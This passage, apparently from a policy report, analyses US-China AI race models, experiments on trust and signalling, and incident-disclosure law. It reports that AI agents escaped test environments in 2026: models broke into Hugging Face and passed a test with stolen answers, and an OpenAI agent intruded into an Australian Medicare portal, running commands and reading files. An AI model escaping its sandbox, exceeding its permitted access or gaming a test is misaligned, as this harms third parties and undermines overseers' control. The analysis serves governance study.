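| One races: the racer | 10 − 2.5 = 7.5 | 10 − 7.5 = 2.5 | 20 − 7.5 = 12.5 |
| One races: the other | −2.5 | −7.5 | −7.5 |
| Both race | 5 − 5 = 0 each | 5 − 10 = −5 each | 10 − 10 = 0 each |

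Before the disclosure, racing is the better choice whatever the other state does. It yields 7.5 instead of 5 if the other state shows restraint, and 0 instead of −2.5 if the other state races. Both therefore race and get 0, although each would get 5 if both showed restraint. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it underlies the common argument that if we don't build it, they will. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, disputes that argument and invites readers to put in their own estimates of the risk.

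If a disclosure convinces both states that the risk is 15%, racing against a restrained rival yields only 2.5, which is worse than the 5 from joint restraint. But a state that restrains itself while the other races gets −7.5, which is worse than the −5 from racing too. Each state now does best by matching the other. This is an assurance game with two equilibria, one in which both states restrain themselves and one in which both race. Which one comes about depends on how much each state trusts the other to restrain itself. If a state thinks the other will do so with probability q, its expected payoff is 5q − 7.5(1 − q) from restraint and 2.5q − 5(1 − q) from racing, so restraint is better when q is above 0.5.

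In the last column, the same disclosure also persuades both states that the technology is worth twice as much. A state that races alone gets 12.5, compared with 10 from joint restraint. If the other state races, racing yields 0 and restraint yields −7.5. Racing is therefore the dominant strategy again, even though both states remain just as worried about a disaster.

Joint restraint can hold only while pL, the expected loss from racing alone, exceeds half the prize, W. At a risk of 15%, the prize must be below 15. Disclosure can do harm well before the prize reaches that limit, because states need more trust in each other when the prize is larger. Each state must be at least 70% sure that the other will hold back when W = 12, and 90% sure when W = 14. Two governments with just enough confidence in each other for a prize of 10 would go back to racing at 12.

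### Does a greater danger deter anyone?

When the other state races, the gain from racing too is W/2 − 0.05L, which does not depend on p. By holding back, a state avoids only the extra risk it would add, not the risk its rival already imposes, however large that is.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) bases its theory on the assumption that a disaster would hurt a state equally whether it leads or follows. In the model, the first state to deploy human-level AI pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and that state gains its value V; otherwise both states suffer a loss D. The second state to deploy gains nothing. The expected loss from disaster cancels when a state compares leading with following, so the state prefers to lead whenever V exceeds I/π. However, deployment is worth the risk only when V exceeds the higher threshold of (I + (1 − π)D)/π.

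Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the suicide region, where states deploy even though they expect to lose by it. If I = 1, π = 0.8 and D = 10, for example, a state deploys at any value above 1.25 but expects to gain only above 3.75. Doubling D raises the upper threshold to 6.25 and doesn't change the lower one, so a worse disaster only widens the region. Tan concludes that limited accidents, or "warning shots", will not slow the race.

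Greater danger makes matters worse in one respect in this model, because it gives a state that thinks its own system is safer than its rival's more reason to lead. Tan calls this added incentive the saviour premium and sets it equal to D multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities of safety. A breach at an American company could raise everyone's estimate of D and also persuade Beijing that American developers are careless. Both changes would increase the premium for China. American officials who saw no comparable Chinese disclosures could reason the same way about China.

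The result assumes that if a state waits, its rival will deploy instead. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon from the research institute RAND, reaches a different conclusion. As Tan summarises it, the report finds that cooperation becomes stable once the harm from a misaligned system exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan attributes the difference to timing, because the RAND report models states that have yet to choose, while his own model takes the rival's acceleration as given. The main question is therefore what each side believes the other would do if it stopped. Formal models cannot answer that question, and a disclosure about a failed test provides little evidence about it.

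Other authors think countries can still choose whether to race. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that superintelligence could cause a war, escape control or disrupt a country's political system, so the United States and China would each prefer that neither build it, but if one pursues it anyway, the other does better to follow. The paper calls this a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a model of the race and adds that racing makes an opponent more likely to race.

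*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to pause or race, where racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe. If both states fear catastrophe enough, each pauses regardless of what the other does. If neither fears it enough, both race, and the temptation to race is greatest when they are level. Two zones lie between these cases. In the zone of trust, each state would pause if sure the other would too. In the zone of subversion, a cautious leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

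Perceived danger is the main variable in this map, so a disclosure that raises it moves both states toward a pause. A smaller advantage for the winner also favors a pause. But confidence that superintelligence can be built at all encourages racing, and a report of models breaking into well-defended systems probably adds to that confidence. Roussel and colleagues believe perceived danger is rising worldwide. Their evidence includes open letters by researchers and polls of Americans, which are poor guides to the views of the Chinese leadership.

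*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) comes closest to modeling how news of AI's danger and news of its power have opposing effects. The paper is about firms, but Fudenberg and Koh think its results might apply to the United States and China. Two firms choose how fast to improve their AI, up to a top speed of 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g. Whenever the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end all profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β.

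If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race and cannot sustain pacing. Above (1 − g)α, always racing is not an equilibrium, because a leader gains by slowing even when its rival does not. Between the two values both patterns are equilibria, as in the assurance game. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, so the firms can sustain pacing at a constant hazard of 0.9. If a disclosure then convinces both firms that progress is more lucrative, and α rises to 3, the cutoffs become 1 and 1.5, and the firms can no longer sustain pacing at that hazard.

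Fudenberg and Koh also study hidden progress. They assume that each firm sees its rival's models only after a fixed delay. A firm that secretly races while the other keeps pace with safety builds a lead of (1 − g) times the delay. At g = 0.5, a delay of six months hides a lead equal to three months of development at full speed. At moderate levels of hazard, pacing is sustainable only if the delay is short enough. Disclosing capability therefore helps in this setting, although it does harm in *Racing to the Precipice*. The results differ because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other over time, while Armstrong's teams choose only once. A firm that knows its rival will soon see it cheating has less reason to cheat.

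One of the models that entered Hugging Face was an unreleased prototype, so OpenAI's post unintentionally shortened this delay in that one case. A pacing agreement would need the same kind of information regularly. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that external evaluators working inside the companies could supply it.

### Spirals, signals and monitoring

In the middle range of these models, the outcome depends on what each side expects of the other. Scholars of international politics have long studied how such expectations go wrong. Jervis, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), starts from the fact that states have no authority above them to enforce promises. When one state arms to protect itself, others respond in kind, and the first state takes their response as proof of hostility and arms further. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* explains that this spiral can lead states into competition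 and even war although all of them want only security.

Jervis thought the security dilemma was more severe in some situations than in others. Cooperation is easier when a state loses little by being cheated, gains little by cheating and expects the other side to cooperate. Rivals are also safer when technology favours defence over attack, and when each can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. In AI hacking, the two are hard to tell apart because they require the same skill. A Chinese programme to guard against escaped American agents would look to American officials much like a programme to build Chinese ones. It is less clear whether attack or defence has the advantage, since the July attacks succeeded but Hugging Face caught its intruder.

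A spiral can stop if a state that wants only security can prove it. Words are not enough, since an aggressive state can say the same things. The political scientist Andrew Kydd argues that the proof must be a costly signal, a gesture that sacrifices so much that a state planning to exploit its rival would not make it.

In the worked example, suppose a signal would persuade a state's rival to hold back. A state that believes the risk is 15% would then move from mutual racing to mutual restraint, raising its payoff from −5 to 5, a gain of 10. A state that privately puts the risk at 5% would use the same signal to race alone, raising its payoff from 0 to 7.5. Only the first state would therefore benefit from sending a signal that reduces the sender's payoff by between 7.5 and 10. If the reduction were smaller than 7.5, both kinds of state would send the signal, so the rival could not use it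 to tell them apart.

Most of the disclosures of 2026 are poor signals by this standard. OpenAI and Meta had little choice but to disclose. Anthropic's disclosure was more voluntary and did some harm to its reputation, but that harm fell on a company, while Beijing worries about the American government's intentions. Admitting an accident also shows poor control rather than good will. A pause in training is closer to Kydd's idea, because it gives up some of the lead that a racer would want to keep. But OpenAI gave internal reasons for its pauses and did not present them as an offer to anyone.

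*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a second model by the same economists, studies two firms that can each stop for good at any time. Neither firm knows whether the other is rational or a type that never stops, so the outcome depends on how much they trust each other. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When it is moderate, the firms may stop immediately or race to ruin. When it is high, the chance that two rational firms race forever shrinks rapidly toward zero.

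In this model, greater transparency does not always help. When trust is moderate, somewhat faster detection can eliminate the equilibrium in which both firms stop at once, because a firm that quickly learns its rival has stopped loses little by waiting for the rival to go first. Much faster detection restores that equilibrium. A channel that carried occasional, belated notices of incidents might speed up detection only enough to eliminate the equilibrium, while continuous monitoring would be more likely to restore it.

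Continuous monitoring may reveal too much, however. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue that states seldom agree to limit their weapons, despite the high cost of arming, because inspections that reveal enough to confirm compliance may also reveal enough to threaten the inspected state's security. If no arrangement can confirm compliance without threatening that security, the states reach no agreement, even when both would like one. The main results also hold in an appendix extension in which both states may arm.

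AI seems to be a hard case because the records that would show whether a model stayed inside its test environment also show what it can do and which defences it got through. OpenAI's competitors wanted these details in July to check their own tests, and a foreign intelligence service would want them too. This conflicts with *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, in which more visibility into internal models always makes pacing easier to sustain, and seeing a rival's capability never helps anyone copy or attack it. An evaluator who reported only the level a model had reached, and not the methods behind it, would reduce the conflict, provided that Washington and Beijing both trusted the evaluator.

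Coe and Vaynman's argument applies most strongly to verified limits. It does not rule out a simple incident notice, which exposes far less than an inspection. If the argument is right, states could exchange warnings for years without getting closer to limits they can verify.

### Where the assumptions bend

Most of these models assume a single prize, nearly all of which goes to the winner. That is a strong assumption for a technology with many uses and many sellers, and relaxing it changes the results quickly. In the last column of the worked example, a lone racer that had to give one eighth of its prize to the other state would get 17.5 − 7.5 = 10, the same as under joint restraint. With a share between one eighth and three eighths, the two states are back in an assurance game. Above three eighths, restraint is the better choice whatever the other state does. Tan similarly finds that equal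 sharing eliminates the suicide region. *The IAEA Solution* models a bargain of this kind, in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous line of work. When the rewards of leadership are high, the bargain holds only for certain sizes of the gap between them.

The models also assume that a disaster hurts everyone. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that *Racing to the Precipice* sets every firm's payoff at zero after a disaster, whoever caused it. The breaches of 2026, by contrast, harmed particular organisations, and no one has shown that they harmed China. An official who counts them as evidence about shared losses has to infer the risk of a large global accident from small local ones. An official could fully believe OpenAI's account and still not make that inference.

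Restraint would be easier if each state suffered only from its own accidents. Suppose this were so in the middle column of the worked example, and a state that raced had a 15% chance of an accident. If the other state raced, a state would get 0 by restraining itself and 5 − 7.5 = −2.5 by racing as well. Restraint would then be the better choice whatever the other state did, so neither would need to trust the other. Tan's remedy also gives the racer a loss that its rival does not share. Developers would have to post a large deposit, which they would forfeit if they deployed a system without an independent safety certificate.

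Honest disclosure is the weakest of the assumptions. In the models of Armstrong and of Emery-Xu, accurate information about capability arrives from outside, whereas real developers decide what to publish. OpenAI's first post left out the warnings it had missed, and a company could also exaggerate a capability to impress investors. *Racing to the Precipice* recommends secrecy in some conditions but notes in a footnote that it can make trust harder to build. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that racing tends to promote secrecy. If so, honest information will become scarcer as the race intensifies.

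An honest report must also convince the other side. Suppose that Washington comes to believe the risk is 15%, while Beijing sees the warning as a ploy to slow China down and keeps its estimate at 5%. Racing is then still Beijing's best option by its own estimate. Washington can foresee this, and it races too because it expects −5 from racing and −7.5 from restraint. In this example, a disclosure that persuades only the discloser's own government changes neither state's behaviour, and Washington's expected payoff falls from 0 to −5. Experiments are needed to show how people respond to such signals in practice.

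Every model here that includes states treats each as a single player, but companies made the disclosures. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model competition among firms and find that spreading a fixed stock of resources over more firms leads them to put more of it into speed and less into safety. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though each expects to be worse off if it succeeds. *Racing to the Precipice* likewise finds that danger rises with the number of teams when every team knows all teams' capabilities, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that the least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone.

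Within one country, a breach at one company can make its competitors more careful about testing but also more eager to match what its models did. A government that wanted restraint would have to impose it on all of them. Its rival abroad would need to be confident that every company was holding back, and the 50% threshold in the worked example is harder to reach for several companies than for one. If the government could not force any company to comply and three companies decided independently, each would have to be about 79% likely to hold back for there to be a 50% chance that all three did.

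## What experiments, simulations and surveys show

Experiments that directly test whether admitting an AI incident changes trust between rival states are hard to find. In a simple design, researchers would tell one group of Americans that a Chinese developer had admitted a breach, tell a second group that an American firm had exposed the same breach, and tell a third group nothing. They would then ask all three groups how much they trusted Beijing and whether they wanted an agreement with it, and repeat the experiment in China with the roles reversed. Existing studies cover parts of this design, but most concern trade, territory or weapons, so their results apply to AI incidents only by inference.

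### Messages about an AI race

The closest experiment on AI itself dates from 2019. Americans read one of several messages about an AI arms race with China, then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI and whether it should cooperate with China. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, found that the messages did little to change people's views, except for a warning about the risks of an arms race. That warning reduced agreement with more military investment by 27%, and people who read it were also more likely to see investing and cooperating as incompatible.

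This modestly supports the hopeful hypothesis, since news of danger reduced enthusiasm for racing. But the danger in that message was the race itself, whereas the disclosures of 2026 described faulty tests. A reader could easily conclude from them that American laboratories needed better test environments rather than a deal with China.

The forum post *conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes a much smaller experiment, which used a crisis instead of a warning. Its 42 participants came from the Telegram channel of LessWrong, a web forum where AI risk is a common topic. About half of them first imagined being an American president who learns of a Chinese AI breakthrough. Everyone then estimated the chances of four cooperative actions by the two countries. Imagining the crisis may have raised these estimates, but with about 21 people in each group, only a very large effect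 could be distinguished from chance. The experiment also measured whether people expected cooperation, not whether they wanted it.

News of a state's own power may make it more afraid of others, whereas in the formal models it is learning of a rival's strength that gives a state more reason to hurry. *The Damocles Delusion* finds that members of the Russian elite who felt their own country was powerful saw more threat from others. In an experiment in the United States, rising power also increased perceived threat compared with declining power. A text analysis of declassified American documents from the Cold War found the same pattern in officials' private discussions of the Soviet Union, China and the Viet Cong. If the pattern holds for AI, a report that American models can break into well-defended systems could make Americans more afraid of China, as well as the Chinese more afraid of America.

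### Seeing the rival's side

An admission could reduce mistrust by helping each side see the other's difficulties. Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024) tested a version of this idea in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*. They ran parallel survey experiments on the Chinese and American publics and prompted some respondents to consider the other side's point of view. People in both countries tended to regard their own side's actions as defensive without realising how those actions looked to the other side, and this tendency was stronger among Chinese respondents. Taking the rival's perspective often shifted people's policy preferences towards escalation. It backfired when people already felt that the rival threatened their identity or goals, perhaps because considering its point of view convinced them that it meant harm.

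In *Perceiving a Competitor*, a review of such research for the US Army War College, Abbe (2026) calls this a paradox because competition makes accurate perception more valuable but also makes perception more biased. Abbe recommends that officials look for evidence of a rival's views instead of imagining them. Under that advice, a disclosure is useful for its checkable details, such as dates, logs and the contractor's name, and not for its appeal to a shared predicament.

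Abbe also writes that when the motive behind an action is unclear, American observers tend to explain it by the actor's character, while East Asian observers consider a wider range of causes. An American official reading about a Chinese breach might therefore be quicker to infer recklessness than a Chinese official reading about an American one. But Abbe also finds that Chinese observers see the United States more negatively than Americans see China, so this difference is a weak reason to expect Beijing to interpret an American breach charitably.

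Bell and Quek (2025) tested whether anything eases this kind of thinking. In parallel experiments in both countries, in early 2020 and again in mid-2023, they reminded people of facts that theorists expect to be calming: defensive weapons can differ visibly from offensive ones, the two economies depend on each other, nuclear weapons deter attack, and the other side feels threatened too. None of the reminders easily reduced the sense of threat. But a line in a questionnaire is much weaker than weeks of news about a real breach, so these results do not rule out an effect from a real disclosure.

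Ordinary survey respondents may be a better guide to how leaders behave than critics suppose. Kertzer compared 162 pairs of treatments that researchers had tried on both political elites and the public, and found that scholars overstate the gap between the two. Advisers may not correct a leader's errors, because in three large experiments by Kertzer and colleagues, groups were as prone as individuals to intentionality bias, the tendency to see purpose in what may be an accident.

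### Whether signals are believed

Of the American companies that disclosed breaches in the summer of 2026, only Anthropic clearly announced its own before anyone else could. That may help a company's credibility with its customers, but a rival country's defence ministry may fully believe the admission and fear the company more.

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested reassurance between rivals with a laboratory game based on Kydd's theory of costly signals. Each player is benign or hostile and knows only its own type. A benign player gets 2 if both cooperate, 1 if it alone defects, 0 if both defect and −1 if it alone cooperates. A hostile player gets 2 if it alone defects but only 1 if both cooperate. In a single round, a benign player should therefore cooperate only if it is more than 50% sure that the other is benign.

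The players meet twice, and the experimenters vary the stakes of the first meeting. A hostile player will cooperate when those stakes are trivial, so as to exploit the other player later, while even a benign player will not risk cooperating when they are very high. Kydd's theory holds that some level in between always lets benign players identify each other, however little they trust each other at first. Participants reassured each other best at intermediate stakes, but they cooperated less often than the theory predicts, and pairs of benign players still frequently competed. Low initial trust also made cooperation substantially harder. If governments behave similarly, disclosure will work worst between states that trust each other least, which are also the states that need it most.

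Senders also seem to overrate their own signals. The University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page for the political scientist Kai Quek summarises three experiments, published in 2016. Players with more resolve were more likely to pay for a costly signal, but recipients did not give way as the senders expected. In later experiments, Quek found that several kinds of signal gained credibility when they cost a lot, but only one kind, a cost that the sender can reduce later, also worked when it cost little. Tan's proposed refundable safety deposit for developers looks closer to this kind of signal than a blog post does.

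A 2018 study by Kertzer, Yarhi-Milo and Renshon found that costly signals also changed how members of the Israeli parliament judged an opponent's resolve, but the size of the change depended on each member's general outlook on foreign policy. A 2025 experiment found that groups formed stronger first impressions of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and revised them less. Both studies concern threats, where the sender wants to look determined, whereas a safety disclosure should make the sender look less dangerous. If first impressions are as hard to change in that setting, a delay like the five days in which Hugging Face's intruder was an unnamed "attacker" would matter a great deal between rival states.

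In *The Elusive Consensus*, Lin and Ralston (2026) studied how Americans react to reassurance from China. In December 2022 they surveyed 1,270 American foreign policy experts, including former senior officials, and 1,931 members of the public. Respondents read that China's foreign minister had said worries about the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme, were overstated. Some read no reason to support this claim, while others read that China was waiving African debts, that everyone could gain, or that the United States invested in Africa in the same way. Lin and Ralston found only weak evidence of an American consensus on how threatening China was or how to read its signals. Americans would probably be similarly divided over a Chinese company's admission of an AI security incident.

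Incident reports supply information but do not bind anyone to future restraint, so even a report that everyone believed might leave the main obstacle to cooperation in place. In laboratory games that Quek published in 2015, conflict rose sharply when players could not commit to keeping a bargain as power shifted between them. Whether they had private information made no significant difference.

### Acting out an AI race

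"Intelligence Rising" is a tabletop exercise in which teams play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, describe 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. In each turn, the teams choose policies and research investments without seeing one another's choices, and a team can keep its choices secret. A facilitator decides the results, sometimes by rolling dice.

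When companies made all their research public, they almost always ended up racing each other. Secrecy was no safer, because teams spied on each other, stole models and broke promises in private. Military forces seemed less destabilising than cyber forces, which teams could build up without being seen. The effect of openness therefore depended on what it revealed, since competitors could use a published breakthrough to advance their own work, while a visible army only let them see its size.

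Players seldom agreed to slow down. When they did, the facilitator could ask each team privately whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with substantial research resources cheated. Warnings had limited effect. New AI products kept causing problems, but governments mostly reacted to the latest problem. No team delayed its most advanced system because of an immediate safety worry, although facilitators almost always offered that choice. The better endings came from recognizing the danger early, building trust over years, and adopting treaties with strong verification.

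The players were mostly young, educated and Western. Of the 43 games, 21 took place in Britain, seven in the United States, eight online and none in mainland China. Five were held at conferences of the effective altruism movement, which takes a strong interest in AI risk, and others were run for AI companies, think tanks and university courses. At least 39 games included an AI expert, but Western players made most of the decisions for the Chinese side.

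Nobody can turn the game's results into real-world probabilities. The designers wrote the rules so that companies would get ahead of governments that failed to act, and they gave each team its own conditions for winning. The same three people designed the game, ran it, and later drew the lessons from memory, with standard written records for only 17 games. A finding that cheating was common shows how such players behave under such rules. It can help identify ways an agreement might fail, but it can't be used to estimate how often one would.

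### Opinion after the breaches

Three American polls from the autumn of 2026 show public opinion after the disclosures. They appear in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. An earlier poll, in Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025), gives some idea of opinion beforehand.

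| Poll | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup and SCSP, published October 2025 | Likelihood that foreign governments will use AI to attack the US within 20 years | Nearly 9 in 10 at least somewhat likely; 43% very likely |
| CBS News/YouGov, September 16–18, 2026, 2,051 adults | Pace of AI, and competition with China | Most want to slow AI but not stop it; most also want the US to develop it faster than China |
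| AP-NORC, October 2026 | Whether AI is developing "too fast", "about right" or "too slow" | 64%, 27% and 8% |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | Importance of various aims for the US government | About 8 in 10 call human control "extremely" or "very" important; slightly under half say so of competing with China |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | Risk of AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% see a high risk |

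As the CBS result illustrates, Americans can want AI to slow down and also want to stay ahead of China without contradiction, but they can get both only if China slows down too. The AP-NORC figures suggest that control matters more to Americans than competition, but respondents rated each aim separately and never had to choose between them.

None of these polls isolates the effect of the disclosures, and concern was already rising. A Bentley University–Gallup survey found that the share of adults under 30 who think AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Global Times' *Real challenge for development of AI in US may be at home* (2026), a commentary in a Chinese state-run newspaper, attributed the unease mainly to fear for jobs and contrasted it with China's progress in putting AI to use. A Chinese reader would have learned from it that the problem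 was a domestic American one rather than one the two countries shared.

There is less evidence on Chinese opinion. Defense One (2025) cites a survey by the communications firm Edelman that found American trust in AI had fallen from 50% in 2019 to 35%, and contrasts low trust across the West with higher trust in China. People who trust AI may be less likely to see a foreign accident as a warning about their own laboratories.

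Chinese public opinion would not necessarily stop Beijing from cooperating. In a 2015 survey experiment by Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston, Chinese respondents judged a leader who made concessions in a territorial dispute. Approval rose when the leader cited China's peaceful identity, the harm conflict would do to development, or UN mediation, and fell when the leader backed down under American military threats. An AI agreement would probably be easier to defend in China if it did not look like a response to American pressure.

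### From a company to its state

The laboratory games, survey experiments and role-playing all suggest that reassurance is weakest where trust is already low. Their results are less consistent on whether awareness of danger leads to restraint. Poll respondents want AI to slow down, and a warning about arms races reduced support for military investment, but players who knew the risks well still deployed their systems. Incentives may explain the difference, since only the players had to give up a chance of winning to be cautious. Governments are closer to the players' position, although they would also have to live with a disaster.

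Trust in a company probably carries over to its government only weakly. Li's *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* reports parallel surveys in the United States and China on whom people trust to govern AI. In both countries, respondents trusted their own government most and the rival government least, with technology firms in between. People therefore distinguish between firms and states, and a Chinese reader could think better of Anthropic for its candour without changing their view of the US government. Li also found that people who saw AI as beneficial to society trusted a wide range of actors more, including rivals. That is only a correlation, but it raises the possibility that frightening disclosures could lower trust in everyone.

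The carry-over may also differ between China and the United States. In "Intelligence Rising", the teams playing China and its technology company usually behaved as one actor without being told to, while American companies often acted without their government's knowledge. If American officials also see Chinese companies and their government as one actor, they would read a Chinese developer's admission as a message from Beijing, which would give it more diplomatic weight but also make them more suspicious of it. Beijing could infer much less about Washington's intentions from an American company's admission.

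## What disclosure cost the companies and what the law required

Disclosures can change how rival states see each other only if developers keep making them. A company will disclose an incident if the law requires it to, or if its managers expect silence to do the company more harm. In July 2026, American law probably did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach to anyone. Other developers can therefore best judge the consequences of disclosure by what happened to OpenAI and Anthropic afterwards.

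### American state laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents". The three laws define the term identically, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). The definition covers four kinds of incident, three of which require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face breach caused no such harm, so it could count only as the remaining kind, in which a model deceives its developer.

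OpenAI's models tried to pass a test with stolen answers after getting around their restrictions, which may amount to deception. But they may simply have used every means available, and it was unclear from the public accounts in July whether they had tried to hide anything. The laws make an exception for tests meant to bring out deception. Arnold and Llerena think the breach arguably falls outside that exception, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an attack on a real company. They think the hardest requirement to meet is a materially higher risk of catastrophe, because the breach caused limited financial damage and no physical harm.

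They object that this gets the order wrong. A developer often cannot tell whether a model was deceptive, or whether the risk has risen, until someone investigates, and reports are supposed to start that investigation. The reports need little more than a date and a brief summary. OpenAI's August 26 technical report went much further and included a list of missed alarms.

### Europe, China and the industry's own agreement

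The European Union's AI Act imposes a broader duty. Article 55 requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks of developing them, document their safety tests and report serious incidents, as KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* explains. OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the EU's code of practice for such models, which sets deadlines for reporting these incidents.

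But the Act exempts some research carried out before a model reaches the market, and lawyers disagree about whether that covers the July tests. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes an official of the European Commission, the EU's executive, who said the Commission will not apply the rules during testing. The official said they do apply once a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market, and thought this had happened with Hugging Face. A developer's duties would then depend on where an escaped model goes, which the developer may not find out for months. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people familiar with the Commission's plans, who said the breaches could also count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, wherever the models ended up.

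China has much shorter deadlines, though for a different kind of event. Its national measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, give most network operators four hours to report a serious incident. An operator that took reasonable precautions and reported promptly can expect lighter treatment, while one whose concealment led to serious harm faces heavier penalties. The reporting thresholds concern damage such as large data leaks, so an escape like that of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which harmed no third party, would probably fall below them. Because the duty falls on whoever runs the affected network, the measures would also do little to make a Chinese developer report that its model had entered a foreign company's systems.

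The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement is voluntary, and members may use what they receive only for safety and security. The July breaches do not fit neatly into its categories of flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities. The models' hacking skill was clearly a capability of concern, but the fault in Irregular's test set-up, which other developers most needed to hear about, was a contractor's mistake rather than a flaw in any model.

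| Rule | What must or may be reported | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US state laws (California, New York, Illinois) | Actual harm, or deception of the developer that shows a higher risk of catastrophe | California: 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger. New York: 72 hours | State authorities; in California, the Office of Emergency Services | California exempts reports from public records requests |
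| EU AI Act and code of practice | Serious incidents, including serious harm to health, property or critical infrastructure | 2 to 15 days by type; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Officials must protect confidential information; they can share it abroad under confidentiality agreements |
| China's cybersecurity measures | Serious network incidents, such as a leak of over a million people's data | 4 hours for most operators; 1 hour for critical infrastructure | Cyberspace authorities; for critical infrastructure, its regulator and the police | Reports go to officials, not the public |
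| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | None | Other member companies | Use limited to safety and security |
| Australia's plans, November 2026 | AI safety incidents, possibly including near misses | Not yet set | The national government | Some protection for those who report |

California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident. A company that finds an incident by reviewing its records therefore faces a deadline it would not have faced if it had never looked.

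### The Medicare portal breach

Australia had no such law in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent broke into a government website there. The government later tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament, and the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on them.

OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. Early on June 19, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. It found it could run commands on the server through the public reporting page without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test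 file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

Services Australia did not notice the intrusion. OpenAI found it by August 12, during a review of old runs prompted by the July Hugging Face breach. Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026) reports that Sam Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on September 1 and did not mention the intrusion. On September 10, OpenAI sent an email about a "security vulnerability" to an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public. That was about 29 days after discovery, nearly twice as long as California allows for the incidents its law covers.

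The government then added to the delay. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the flaw on September 15. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard nine days after the email arrived. By then officials were worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. Even a prompt notice would have been slow to reach senior officials through that inbox.

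Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on September 23 while attending the UN General Assembly in New York. He said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and that the way it had notified the government was also unacceptable. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". The company apologised on September 29, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew to Sydney to apologise again before a parliamentary inquiry on October 6. He said that OpenAI had wanted more facts before contacting those affected, and had learned that it was better to inform them even with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that the company had by then confirmed access to data on at least five federal and state websites.

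Companies had begun to compete on prompt notice, at least in front of legislators, and Anthropic used the same hearing to contrast itself with OpenAI. Its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said the company had looked for similar cases in Australian government systems and found none. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports his claim that Anthropic would have told the government of any breach within days.

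On October 12 the inquiry recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also called for companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). On November 10 the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its own review and announced an AI safety regulator. The regulator could impose significant penalties on companies that do not "rapidly" notify the government of cybersecurity incidents or that refuse independent checks, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Legislation is due in 2027.

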